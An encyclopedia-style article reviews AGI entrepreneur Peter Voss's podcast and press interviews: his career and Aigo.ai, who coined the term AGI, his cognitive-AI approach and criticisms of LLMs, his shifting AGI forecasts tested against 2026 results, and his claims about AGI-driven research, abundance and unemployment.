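# Peter Voss's podcast and press interviews on AGI and its benefits

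## Peter Voss and the record of his interviews

Peter Voss is a German-born engineer and software entrepreneur who runs Aigo.ai, a small company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Voss, who helped popularise the term, uses it to mean a machine that can learn, think and reason across any cognitive task a human can. Since about 2010 he has explained AGI to interviewers ranging from futurist bloggers to marketing podcast hosts. He tells them that the AI industry has taken the wrong technical approach, that AGI will bring abundance, and that it will not wipe anyone out.

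Voss contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which is built to solve one problem or set of problems. His usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s but could not play checkers. In Agiledrop's *Peter Voss* (2023), a podcast episode for people who run digital projects, he said the intelligence lay more with the programmers than with the machine. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they fit neither label well. Voss grants that ChatGPT has a far broader range than Deep Blue but denies that it is AGI. The American radio programme Science Friday gave much the same ranking.

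Two other terms come up often. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI doom is the view that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Voss dismisses worries about both.

### From inverters to chatbots

Voss moved from Germany to South Africa at twelve. The fullest account of his career is *Peter Voss*, a profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation. He started as an electrician on diesel generating sets, worked his way up to designing large static inverters, and in 1979 founded Electronic Designs to build microprocessor controls for industry. He then fell in love with software, as he has repeatedly told interviewers. His next company sold a package that ran a medium-sized firm's accounts and operations. The company grew to 400 people and went public in 1987, on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange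 according to Danaylov's *Peter Voss on AI* (2014). Voss sold his interest in 1992 or 1993 (the biographies differ) and moved to the United States in 1995.

The sale gave him time to think about a problem that bothered him in his own software, which crashed or printed an error message in any situation the programmer had not foreseen. Voss says he spent five years studying intelligence: theory of knowledge, how children and animals learn, what IQ tests measure, and what AI researchers had already tried. Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an undated article for business readers, gives the figure as ten years. Eight or nine years passed between the sale and his first AI company, so the longer figure probably covers that whole period.

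That company was Adaptive AI, which Voss founded in December 2001, according to a biography on the podcast site Podbean. Its engineers spent about five years turning his design into code. In 2008 he launched Smart Action to sell the result to call centres as a phone-answering system. He told Emerj that people hate getting a computer on the line, but would hate it less with his system.

In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, a video interview from the first half of 2026, Voss gave his own version of what followed. The investors he had taken on did not share his goal of human-level AI, so they sold the company. In 2013 he started AGI Innovations to develop the next version of the engine, and its prototype assistant became Aigo in 2017. Development again took about five years, and investors again wanted sales soon, a history that Voss said "sounds very repetitive."

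Voss had told Emerj years earlier that there are "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow." He explained that entering human knowledge by hand gets good results faster and more cheaply than teaching a system to learn, so a company with customers gradually moves away from general AI.

Aigo's best-known contract is with 1-800-Flowers, an American gift retailer that used to hire 3,000 temporary staff for the two weeks around Valentine's Day. Voss says Aigo's chatbot took over the chat support and automated 90% of it, but he is the only source for that figure. He also says Aigo's staff first had to enter the business rules manually, which took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work. He says an AGI would learn the job by reading the manuals, which the chatbot could not do.

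In a second episode a few months after the first, Agiledrop's *Peter Voss - What's missing in today's artificial intelligence*, Voss said ChatGPT's success had prompted him to set up a separate team for AGI. In 2024, he said in The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss* that Aigo, then ten or twelve people, had put its commercial business on hold a few months earlier, and that he wanted to hire another fifty. When Boom Room spoke to him in 2026, the business was still on hold and he was still raising money.

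### Who named AGI

Interviewers introduce Voss as one of the people who coined the term "AGI" and date it to 2001 or 2002. His account on The Troubadour Podcast explains both dates. Around 2001 he found other people who wanted to return to the founders' aim of building thinking machines, and in 2002 they decided to write a book about it.

Voss says he settled on the title with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel, the researcher who edited the book. They rejected "Real AI" as too provocative. Voss liked the word "general" because psychologists use the letter *g* for the general intelligence that IQ tests try to measure.

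Goertzel remembers it differently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), he wrote that he emailed friends for a better title for the book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin, and that Legg came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". The two editors adopted it without great enthusiasm. Goertzel does not mention Voss in that account, and he again named only Legg in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

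By 2020 Goertzel was less sure. In AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, a clip from Lex Fridman's show, he said that either Legg or Voss had made the suggestion in a private email discussion. He credited both men with the point about *g* and guessed that each might believe he had invented the term.

Neither of them used it first. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had written of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Goertzel learned of it only after his own book was out. (He and Voss both put the book's publication in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007 and, like Goertzel's earlier accounts, credits Legg with the suggestion.)

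Legg most likely suggested the term AGI. The two accounts Goertzel gave closest to the event agree, and since he doesn't claim to have coined the term himself, he gains nothing by crediting one friend over another. Voss took part in the discussion and wrote a chapter for the book, so it is fair to call him one of the people who chose the name. The claim that he coined it alone comes mainly from hosts. DiscoPosse Podcast's *Podcast Episode 158 Artificial General Intelligence with Aigo.ai founder, Peter Voss* (2021) gives him sole credit, and Keen, in *Why Generative AI is a Technological Dead End*, writes that he "invented" the term. When Voss tells the story in the transcripts, he shares the credit.

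### Who was listening

Voss's early interviewers were futurists. Sander Olson interviewed him around 2010 for Next Big Future, a site for technology enthusiasts. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted Adam Ford's video interview with him, *How Have Approachs to AI Changed Over the Years?* (2013). Nikola Danaylov, who runs Singularity Weblog, then interviewed him for nearly two hours over two episodes. The first covered Bertrand Russell, Ayn Rand, the Turing test and "friendly" AI. The second, *Peter Voss [Part 2]* (2014), covered free will, consciousness and whether higher intelligence can make us moral. Voss fit in with them. Lifeboat Foundation lists his interests as including cryonics, calorie restriction and Objectivism, Rand's philosophy of reason and individual freedom.

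In the early 2020s, Voss began speaking mainly to business audiences. He talked to marketers in Bigeye's *Cognitive AI with Peter Voss*, to buyers of workplace software in AvePoint's *A Look into the Future with Artificial General Intelligence*, and to software developers in thoughtbot's *Peter Voss*. Digitally Curious, another business podcast, also interviewed him. On these shows he discussed both AGI and customer service. His conversation with Camille Morhardt of Intel, for the company's InTechnology series, ranges from Helen Keller's senses to what a retailer should remember about a customer's niece. Cybersecurity Inside (2024), which also carried the episode, dates it to 25 March 2024. That July he appeared on AI and the Future of Work, in an episode that Metacast lists as *Peter Voss, AGI Co-inventor and CEO at Aigo.ai, On Making AI Smarter* (2024).

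Meanwhile, ChatGPT had made the general public curious about AI. The host of The Troubadour Podcast, which is about literature, called himself an ignoramus about AI but used ChatGPT all the time. A Beginner's Guide to AI's *Meet the Man Who Coined "AGI"* (2025) re-ran an older conversation for newcomers. Andrew Keen's general-interest show followed within weeks, and in June 2025 Voss joined Professor William Hahn for a public talk, MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss*. Voss still appeared on business shows such as Boom Room, many of whose viewers are company founders. But the way shows promoted him had changed. Danaylov's 2014 notes are mostly about minds and morals, whereas Keen and Boom Room advertised Voss as the man who says the industry is building the wrong thing.

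| Date | Interview | Audience | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Sander Olson, Next Big Future | Futurists | Written interview |
| 9 January 2013 (posted) | Adam Ford, on IEET | Futurists | No; video |
| 4 April and 4 May 2014 | Danaylov, Singularity Weblog (two parts) | Futurists | No; audio, video and show notes |
| Undated, 2013 or later | Emerj | Business readers | No; article with short quotations |
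| 26 August 2021 | DiscoPosse Podcast | Technology workers | Show notes |
| 27 April 2023 | Agiledrop, first episode | Digital business | Yes |
| 2023, a few months later | Agiledrop, second episode | Digital business | Yes |
| 25 March 2024 | Intel, InTechnology | Technology and business | Yes |
| 8 July 2024 | AI and the Future of Work, on Metacast | Business | Yes |
| 2024 | The Troubadour Podcast | Readers of literature | Yes |
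| 26 April 2025 (repost) | A Beginner's Guide to AI | General public | Show notes |
| About May 2025 | Keen, Keen On America | General public | Show notes with video |
| 5 June 2025 | William Hahn, on MPCR Lab | University and public | Notice only |
| First half of 2026 | Boom Room | Founders, technology followers | Yes |

Where only show notes exist, the wording is the host's or a publicist's. This matters most for 2014, when Voss spoke at greatest length about ethics and free will. Danaylov's notes show which subjects came up but very little of what Voss argued.

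### The sales pitch and the hosts

Voss's interviews help him sell his AI products. Some of the publicity overstates what the product can do. A September 2023 listing from thoughtbot describes the Aigo chatbot as "powered by Artificial General Intelligence", but Voss told Agiledrop that same year that the chatbot was still a long way from human-level understanding.

He also asks for money in interviews. At the end of the Troubadour conversation, he invited anyone interested to help by "spreading the word or writing us a check". He told Boom Room that Aigo was looking for a partner for its Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of investment, and made his forecast for AGI conditional on new funding.

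In the same interview he accused the big laboratories of ignoring the limits of LLMs because their next funding round depends on it. Voss has a financial interest too, since investors have much less reason to back Aigo if LLMs can become AGI. He settled on his approach some twenty years before ChatGPT, so he can hardly have invented the disagreement to raise money. Still, his figures for Aigo's performance warrant the same skepticism as any founder's.

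Hosts rarely challenge Voss's claims. Tim Butara of Agiledrop called one of his long answers fantastic and said it matched many of his own opinions. Butara's only real objection was that a deteriorating society might misuse AGI. Boom Room's hosts found it hard to believe that investors were not eager to invest in Aigo, and never asked how the system scores on any test. Morhardt was more careful. She interrupted Voss's story about the name to call it "kind of a big claim", and later asked whether LLMs' inability to learn while in use was permanent or just a feature of early versions.

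Only the Troubadour host argued with Voss at length. The host doubted that a machine without a body or feelings could make discoveries unless people guided it, and he would not accept that it could have worked out the principles of the Declaration of Independence by logic. He had no technical training, so he drew his objections from poetry and history, and nobody in the conversation tested Voss's claims about neural networks. Voss had said that an AGI would be able to loosen its own constraints on purpose when a task called for new ideas. When the host asked whether Aigo's system could do that now, Voss admitted, "Not really," and explained that his customers ran call centres and wanted it to follow the rules.

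## How Voss says AGI will be built, and when

Voss's technical argument starts from his complaint that the intelligence in narrow AI such as Deep Blue belongs to the programmers. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Voss and his co-author, Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade, call this external intelligence. A system with internal intelligence would learn new skills by itself and adapt when circumstances changed.

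In his first interview with Agiledrop, Voss applied the complaint even to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing against itself. He credited the engineers who had come up with the right neural network. By that standard no machine, including Aigo, could deserve credit, because people design all of them. The distinction is more useful for asking what a system can still learn after its designers stop working on it.

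### What Voss thinks intelligence requires

Voss proposes to build AGI by listing the abilities that make human intelligence work and then designing a system that has them. He calls this approach cognitive AI. In a 2026 interview with Boom Room, he listed three abilities: learning incrementally in real time from little data, forming abstract concepts, and metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. His longer lists add memory, context and reasoning.

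He explained incremental learning to InTechnology, the Intel podcast, by describing how people read. Someone reading a technical paper tries to make sense of each sentence immediately, notices whether it is new or contradicts something, and may stop to look something up or ask a teacher. By the end of the page, the reader's knowledge has changed. Context matters throughout, and in a conversation it includes who the other person is, what they already know and what the two have said so far. Voss wants short-term and long-term memory to supply that context together.

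*Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) proposes representing concepts as vectors, or lists of numbers. Each number measures a real feature of the thing, such as the speed of a bouncing ball. The system compares vectors to see how alike two things are, groups the similar ones, and then groups the groups. For example, Rover is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Humans keep building on abstractions to form concepts such as honour, marriage and government, which Voss says no animal can do.

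His emphasis on metacognition comes from a project in South Africa, where he helped develop a test of thinking skills without a Western cultural bias. He says he learned there that metacognition predicts general intelligence better than any other single ability. People who automatically choose the mental method that suits a problem tend to be bright in general. He links this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and monitors System 1.

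Voss does not list rich senses among the requirements for AGI. He calls his view the "Helen Hawking" theory of AGI, after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who could barely move. Both were plainly very intelligent, so he thinks a computer screen, a keyboard and a mouse might be enough for an AGI. The host of The Troubadour Podcast objected that Keller still had touch and that Hawking was able-bodied until his twenties. Voss agreed that the analogy was rough, and said nobody yet knows how little contact with the world a mind needs. He also pointed out that ChatGPT seems to know a lot without any senses. That is a good argument that modest senses could be enough, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that LLMs lack grounding in reality.

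### What Aigo has shown so far

Aigo's system stores its knowledge in a knowledge graph, which links entries for things, actions and ideas. Every input can add to the graph or change it, and the programs for learning, generalising and reasoning all work on the same graph. Voss calls the design INSA, for "integrated neuro-symbolic architecture". The "neuro" part does fuzzy pattern matching and the "symbolic" part does logic. He insists that they share one store of knowledge because people switch between pattern matching and logic all the time.

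Two sets of numbers support it, both from *Concepts is All You Need*. In one, Aigo's graph completed a million searches in 446 milliseconds, while Neo4j, a commercial graph database, took about 747 seconds. The paper compares Aigo's graph only with Neo4j, though Voss told Boom Room that it is a thousand times faster than "any commercially available graph database". Fast searches also don't show that the system understands what it finds.

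The other test, from August 2023, measures learning. Voss and Jovanović gave three systems 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones (Tina wants a dog and a cat; actually, Tina only wants a cat). They then asked 737 questions. Aigo, which started with a few thousand general concepts, answered 88.89% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35.33%, and GPT-4 answered under 1%.

GPT-4's score probably reflects its small context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The testers used a version that could hold 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At perhaps ten tokens a sentence, the statements alone would fill about half of that, and if the testers ran everything as one conversation, the questions and answers would soon have pushed the statements out. Claude 2 had room for 100,000 tokens and should have held all of it, so its poor score probably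 has another cause.

Even so, this is weak evidence for a path to AGI. Aigo's people designed the test around what Aigo does best, though the same paper says an outside party should ideally write such benchmarks. The test covers remembering and updating simple facts, but not learning a new skill. Both rival models are more than three years old.

According to the paper, the baseline system in 2023 no longer handled images or sound, and many of its functions were still hard-coded rules. "Adding real-time and background abstraction/concept formation" was listed as future work. Yet Voss told Boom Room that his first prototype, in the early 2000s, already embodied his three requirements, one of which is concept formation. It is hard to see how both can be right, unless the company had since dropped the ability.

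Since Aigo paused its commercial business in 2024, the team has stripped out the handcrafted knowledge that its call-centre product relied on. It now teaches the system in stages, as one would teach a child of three, four or five. About half the staff are what Voss calls "AI psychologists", who have backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and education and write the lessons and tests. He expects the system to learn largely by itself once it reaches the level of an eight- to ten-year-old. He has not told interviewers how it scores on any outside test. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a notice for a talk he gave that February, described the engine as still "being upgraded" to human level.

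### His objections to LLMs

Voss likes to explain what is wrong with LLMs by spelling out GPT, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". He says "generative" means they make things up. When he used ChatGPT for programming in 2023, about eight answers in ten were useful and the other two were plausible but wrong. All ten sounded equally confident, so a person always had to check them.

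Pre-trained means that the developer fixes the core model before anyone uses it. A user can put new information into the prompt, or a company can attach a database, but neither changes the model. Voss compares this to hiring a research assistant who can never learn on the job. In his view, these models will always have this problem because they use the transformer, a type of neural network that needs bulk training.

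He also thinks LLMs learn inefficiently. He says a child can recognise elephants after seeing one picture and learns to speak from a few million words, while an LLM needs trillions. The picture example overstates the child's advantage, because the child has already spent years looking at other things with a visual system shaped by evolution, and a trained LLM can often learn a new word from one example in its prompt. The difference in word counts is much harder to dismiss. His other favourite comparison, between a brain's 20 watts and 20 gigawatts, is unfair because data centres on that scale serve millions of people at once.

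His most technical objection is about concepts. He told InTechnology that in word-to-vector encoding, "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because writers mention dogs and cats together so often, though to a person a dog and a puppy are more closely related. Voss was right to warn that the example might not explain his point exactly. It fits older methods that gave each word one fixed vector, and even there the distances vary with the method and the text. A transformer recalculates a word's vector from the words around it. The broader worry, that an LLM learns how people use words and may miss how things are, doesn't depend on the example.

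Finally, Voss says LLMs have only System 1 and cannot inspect their own reasoning or notice when they don't know something. This fairly described the chatbots of early 2023, but it has held up worse than his other objections, as the results of 2026 show.

### Whose third wave?

Voss often supports his approach by citing DARPA, the US military's research agency, which divides AI into three waves. In his account, the first wave was handcrafted logic, including expert systems and Deep Blue. The second, which hit "like a tsunami" around 2012, was statistical learning from big data. The third is cognitive AI. He told the Troubadour host that a third-wave project starts with understanding intelligence.

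DARPA's own presentation, *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), called the third wave "contextual adaptation". It described systems that would build models to explain what they encounter, and so could learn from few examples and give reasons for their answers. This description overlaps with much of Voss's list, but it doesn't include a requirement to start from human psychology or build a cognitive architecture. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović call cognitive architectures "an obvious candidate" for the third wave. Voss tends to be less cautious in interviews, and listeners could easily think that DARPA had endorsed his method.

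### From "sparks" to "dead end"

Voss spoke more favorably of LLMs in April 2023. Microsoft researchers had just claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and he told Agiledrop that there definitely were some. He said few people had expected such models to do so much, including something that looked very much like reasoning. He thought AGI would need something fundamentally different "in addition to" LLMs.

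A few months later, in his second Agiledrop interview, Voss had found a use for LLMs. He said an AGI needs a huge amount of common sense, and he had always assumed that thousands of people would have to enter it. Now Aigo could extract that knowledge from LLMs and check it with its own reasoning. He told InTechnology that Aigo could ask several models the same question in different ways, or look things up on Wikipedia.

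By 2024 Voss was quoting Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had called LLMs an off-ramp, a distraction and a dead end on the way to AGI. The phrase "dead end" later appeared in the notes for Keen On America, and Voss quoted LeCun again to Boom Room. But the two favor different alternatives to LLMs. LeCun proposes another kind of neural network, which would learn to predict how the world changes, whereas Voss says his own work is the opposite of deep learning.

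Voss's view of LLMs has changed less than his tone. He never thought they would turn into AGI on their own, and in 2026 he still called them super useful for looking things up. But he has gone from discussing what to add to them in 2023 to discussing what should replace them.

### What the AI of 2026 does to his case

Voss made his most testable claim on The Troubadour Podcast in 2024. He said that a real researcher has a goal and pursues it autonomously, and that LLMs could not do this and never would, given the way they work.

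In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that the proof came from an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, which then helped put it into computer-checkable form.

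People did choose the problem, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with a colleague, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. But this human direction doesn't do much to support Voss's claim, because he told the same podcast that people would also set an AGI's ultimate goals and that it would then find its own way. The agents did roughly that for more than three days, so his claim was wrong, at least in mathematics.

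GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closer to Voss's definition of AGI. This benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, according to AGI Society. Only months earlier, Voss had said that learning a new task as easily as a human would be a good test for AGI, and that LLMs fall "dramatically short" of it.

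Passing the test does not prove that a system is AGI, as ARC Prize itself warns. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, makes the same point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answers and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. That matters for Voss's favourite example, the AGI cancer researcher, because no program can check a theory about tumours the way it can check a proof.

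Marcus also noticed that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on how each environment worked, recording the state of the level and what each control did. He has campaigned for years for AI that combines neural networks with symbols, and he felt vindicated. Voss could claim the same for his neuro-symbolic design. But Astra was trained with large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Voss says those methods cannot lead to AGI. A model that keeps notes on a problem and revises its plan also has at least some of the self-management he said was missing.

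### Can LLMs learn on the job?

His objection that the core model never changes has held up better. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores to the harness. ARC Prize's version let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while OpenAI's preserved its reasoning state between requests. Better memory alone therefore raised the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Voss was right that memory is essential, but he underrated how much engineers could achieve by adding it from outside the model. Still, what Astra learns this way does not change its weights, the numbers that store a network's knowledge.

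Voss goes further and says LLMs can never learn incrementally. He told Boom Room that this is impossible for any system that relies on backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. He cited a review he co-authored of more than 200 papers on the problem. This is presumably *Towards Incremental Learning*, which another podcast, Austin Next, lists among his work.

Backpropagation itself doesn't rule this out. It adjusts the weights to reduce an error, and engineers can apply it to one new example as well as to a billion. But the adjustment tends to damage what the network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Two hundred failed attempts would show that the problem is hard, but not that it is insoluble. In 2023 Voss and Jovanović said only that networks "can perform poorly" on old tasks after learning new ones, and the study they cited proposes a way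 to reduce the forgetting.

Voss told InTechnology that he would reconsider the path to AGI if somebody trained a model in bulk and then found a way to update it in real time. Astra's external memory doesn't meet that condition.

His complaint about cost is also still partly valid. ARC Prize spent $26,000 on the run that scored 62.7%, but cheaper systems are catching up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a team called Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. This work by other people is better evidence for the direction Voss favours than anything Aigo has published.

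### The forecasts

Voss has been predicting AGI for about sixteen years, nearly always on the condition that somebody pays for it or adopts the right approach.

| Date | Interview | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Olson | Within a decade | Enough funding |
| Undated, 2013 or later | Emerj | 18 months and 3 years, as reported by the interviewer | None given |
| April 2014 | Danaylov | "[Revised] optimism"; the show notes give no figure | None given |
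| Undated | *The Path to General Artificial Intelligence*, an Actionable Futurist podcast | Under ten years | "If enough effort was put into it" |
| April 2023 | Agiledrop | Very good chance in under ten years, probably sooner | The field adopts the right approach |
| 2024 | The Troubadour Podcast | Possibly under five years | A shift away from LLMs; money to hire 50 people |
| First half of 2026 | Boom Room | About 18 months to the level of a college graduate | Additional funding |

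Voss's first forecast expired around 2020. Since 2023 his implied date has moved earlier, from 2033 to 2029 to late 2027, unlike the familiar pattern in which AGI always stays the same number of years away. But the 18-month estimate he gave Boom Room also appears in the Emerj article, written years earlier.

None of this proves him wrong, because he can always say the money never came. He told Boom Room that AGI would have been possible twenty years ago with enough money. Such a forecast can be tested only if it includes the sum, the deadline and the task the machine must perform. Voss came closest to this in 2024, when he asked for fifty more people, but he didn't promise a specific result by a specific date if he got them.

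Voss has made only one prediction that does not depend on funding. On the Actionable Futurist podcast, he said that none of the big companies would produce AGI because they were like oil tankers and would not turn around quickly. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society notes that neither man named a test. Voss did name one to Boom Room, saying that an AGI should be able to read a call centre's manuals, listen to some calls and start work, knowing when to ask a supervisor for help. If a big company's model can do that with no more preparation than a new employee gets, his prediction will be wrong by his own standard.

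Aigo can offer better evidence without waiting for a large investor. Voss and Jovanović object that existing benchmarks reward specialised skill or wide knowledge, which an early AGI would lack. ARC-AGI-3 requires very little of either, and it needs only simple vision and a few controls, which suits a "Helen Hawking" machine. People outside the company designed it. A good score from a system running on one ordinary computer would support Voss's case more than another forecast would.

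## The benefits Voss expects from AGI

In 2024 the host of The Troubadour Podcast asked Voss what AGI would add to tools like ChatGPT. Voss said people had called AGI a bigger invention than electricity, and that it would speed up research, make goods and services much cheaper, and give everyone a personal assistant. He gave Boom Room the same list in 2026. On The Virtual CISO Podcast in 2023, he had talked about researchers and assistants but not about cheaper goods. Before ChatGPT, he made a more modest promise on Earley, a podcast for companies. He said a good chatbot would answer at once and, if a customer called back minutes later about broken Wi-Fi, remember what it had already suggested.

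### A million cancer researchers

Voss gives nearly the same example of research in each interview. In it, one AGI teaches itself to be a PhD-level cancer researcher, and its owners then make a million copies. The copies work day and night, forget nothing and share what they find. He told AvePoint they would collaborate better than people "because they don't have an ego getting in the way." As a child he heard that a cure for cancer was ten years away, and he says it still is. In other interviews he said the same workforce could work on batteries, pollution, climate change, clean energy and food production.

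Copying is the strongest part of the example. Each human scientist takes many years to train, whereas a copy of a program costs little more than the computer it runs on. At $10,000 a machine, the price Voss suggests for desk work, a million researchers would cost $10 billion, which a rich government could afford. But the copies would all start with the same blind spots, so they could all overlook the same thing.

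They would also have to wait for results. Suppose a research programme takes four years of reading, thinking and design, and six years of experiments and trials that nobody can speed up. Unlimited researchers might cut the four years to almost nothing, but the six would remain, so the programme would finish only about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job cannot go any faster, *N* workers can speed up the whole job by at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*), which approaches 1/*s* as *N* grows.

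The Troubadour host raised a similar objection, that researchers get their data by experimenting on real things. Voss replied that an AGI could ask people, and later robots, to run the experiments. He said even "a brain in a box" could operate remote surgery tools or control simple robots. He added that a vast amount of knowledge sits in research papers that nobody has had time to read and digest.

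Using the unread papers could shorten the four years of reading and design. Robots could run more experiments at once and work all night. Doctors would still have to wait five years to find out whether a patient's cancer comes back in that time.

More intelligence could still make drug trials more productive. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail. If better reasoning raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

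One of the best-documented examples so far is rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months, by early 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Those on the most promising dose gained lung capacity on average, while the placebo group lost some. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and mid-stage, and its results came out more than four years after the company had its candidate. Mathematical proofs don't require patient trials, and Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents needed only days for their Navier–Stokes proof.

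Voss is interested in living longer but rarely connects this to AGI himself. When Bigeye asked which other fields excited him, he named anti-ageing research and said people want to be healthy for longer, not just old for longer. On The Troubadour Podcast, the host, not Voss, brought up longevity. Voss did tell Boom Room that AGI research could help "conquer disease", which would presumably lengthen lives. Treatments for ageing would take the longest to arrive, because the direct way to test one is to see whether people live longer.

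### Better government

Voss also wants to use AGI to improve government. In his second 2023 interview with Agiledrop, he included governance among the problems that millions of AGIs could help solve. As an example, he told the Troubadour host that the way Americans select a president, and the powers they give the office, cannot be the best possible system. He said an AGI could help people think through the alternatives, and that once they had adopted a better system, it would seem as obvious as the Declaration of Independence does now.

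The host was suspicious, because plenty of philosophies claim to be logical. Voss had already said that an AGI would arrive at "very much objectivist principles" without Ayn Rand's help, which makes his case harder to accept for anyone who isn't an Objectivist. People who disagree about taxes or welfare often want different things, and better logic will not resolve that difference. An AGI could still help predict the effects of a new voting rule. But the politicians who won under the old rule would have to vote for the change, and Voss himself noted that slavery lasted partly because some people benefited from it.

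### Machines that do desk work

The second benefit Voss expects is "radical abundance". He says an AGI on a machine costing perhaps $10,000 could do any desk job, with people choosing the goals, though he leaves artistic work out of this claim. Human labour makes up a large part of what things cost, so he expects prices to collapse. He recommended a book called *Radical Abundance* to Agiledrop but could not remember the author, Eric Drexler. Drexler was writing about nanotechnology, and the abundance he describes comes from cheap manufacturing rather than cheap intellectual labour.

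Automating desk work can lower prices only so far. A $10,000 machine that replaces a clerk on $50,000 a year pays for itself in about ten weeks. But if desk work accounts for $30 of a product's $100 price, making that work free still leaves a price of $70, which covers materials, energy, land, manual labour and profit. Robots could reduce the cost of manual labour, and Voss told Boom Room that he was talking to a robotics company about giving its machines an AGI brain. Housing is harder to make cheaper because an AGI cannot repeal the building restrictions that Voss blames for San Francisco's high prices.

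Voss tells investors and interviewers that AGI is a "multi-trillion-dollar" opportunity, partly because companies will pay so much to replace human labour. The savings on wages must be divided among the seller of the AGI, the company that buys it and that company's customers. If many firms sell AGI, competition should push prices down, but a single seller can keep much more of the money.

### Everyone wins the lottery

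Voss told the Troubadour host that AGI would bring "massive, massive unemployment", because humans would offer better value in very few jobs. He said parents might still prefer human teachers for part of the school day. The host expected AGI to create new work, as earlier tools had, and suggested that people would direct the machines. Voss replied by asking how much of anyone's time that would take.

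Voss thinks most people will be glad to stop working. In both of his Agiledrop interviews and on InTechnology, he compared AGI to everybody winning the lottery. On InTechnology, he said people would work very little, if at all, and still live in luxury. When he spoke to Boom Room, he compared AGI to an inheritance instead, and guessed that only 10% of people, or at most 20%, would keep working if they didn't have to.

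The comparison between displaced workers and lottery winners is incomplete because a lottery winner receives money, while a displaced worker loses a wage and gets lower prices. If prices fall by 80%, someone who earned and spent $50,000 a year could live the same way on $10,000, but could not pay even that without an income. The comparison works only if displaced workers own part of what the machines earn or somebody gives them a share.

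Voss did not explain how this would happen when he used the comparison in 2023 and 2024. By 2026 he had accepted that people would need an income. He told Boom Room that he didn't want to be quoted as favouring universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but that "there has to be something like that." He also mentioned the possibility of giving everyone dividend-paying shares in AI companies, but admitted that he had not yet seen a solution that convinced him.

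Basic income and shares are both less secure than a lottery prize, which the winner owns. A government can cut a basic income after the next election. Shares are safer in that respect, but their dividends depend on AI companies making large profits. The competition that makes goods cheap would also shrink those profits and could leave shareholders with little.

Voss expects AGI to take a long time to spread because unions and professions will fight it, so the first people to lose their jobs could lose their wages before prices fall. He foresees plenty of work in helping others adopt AGI and cope with the change. But he also wants AGI assistants to act as psychologists for people who struggle with their new wealth, so it isn't clear how long human helpers would be needed.

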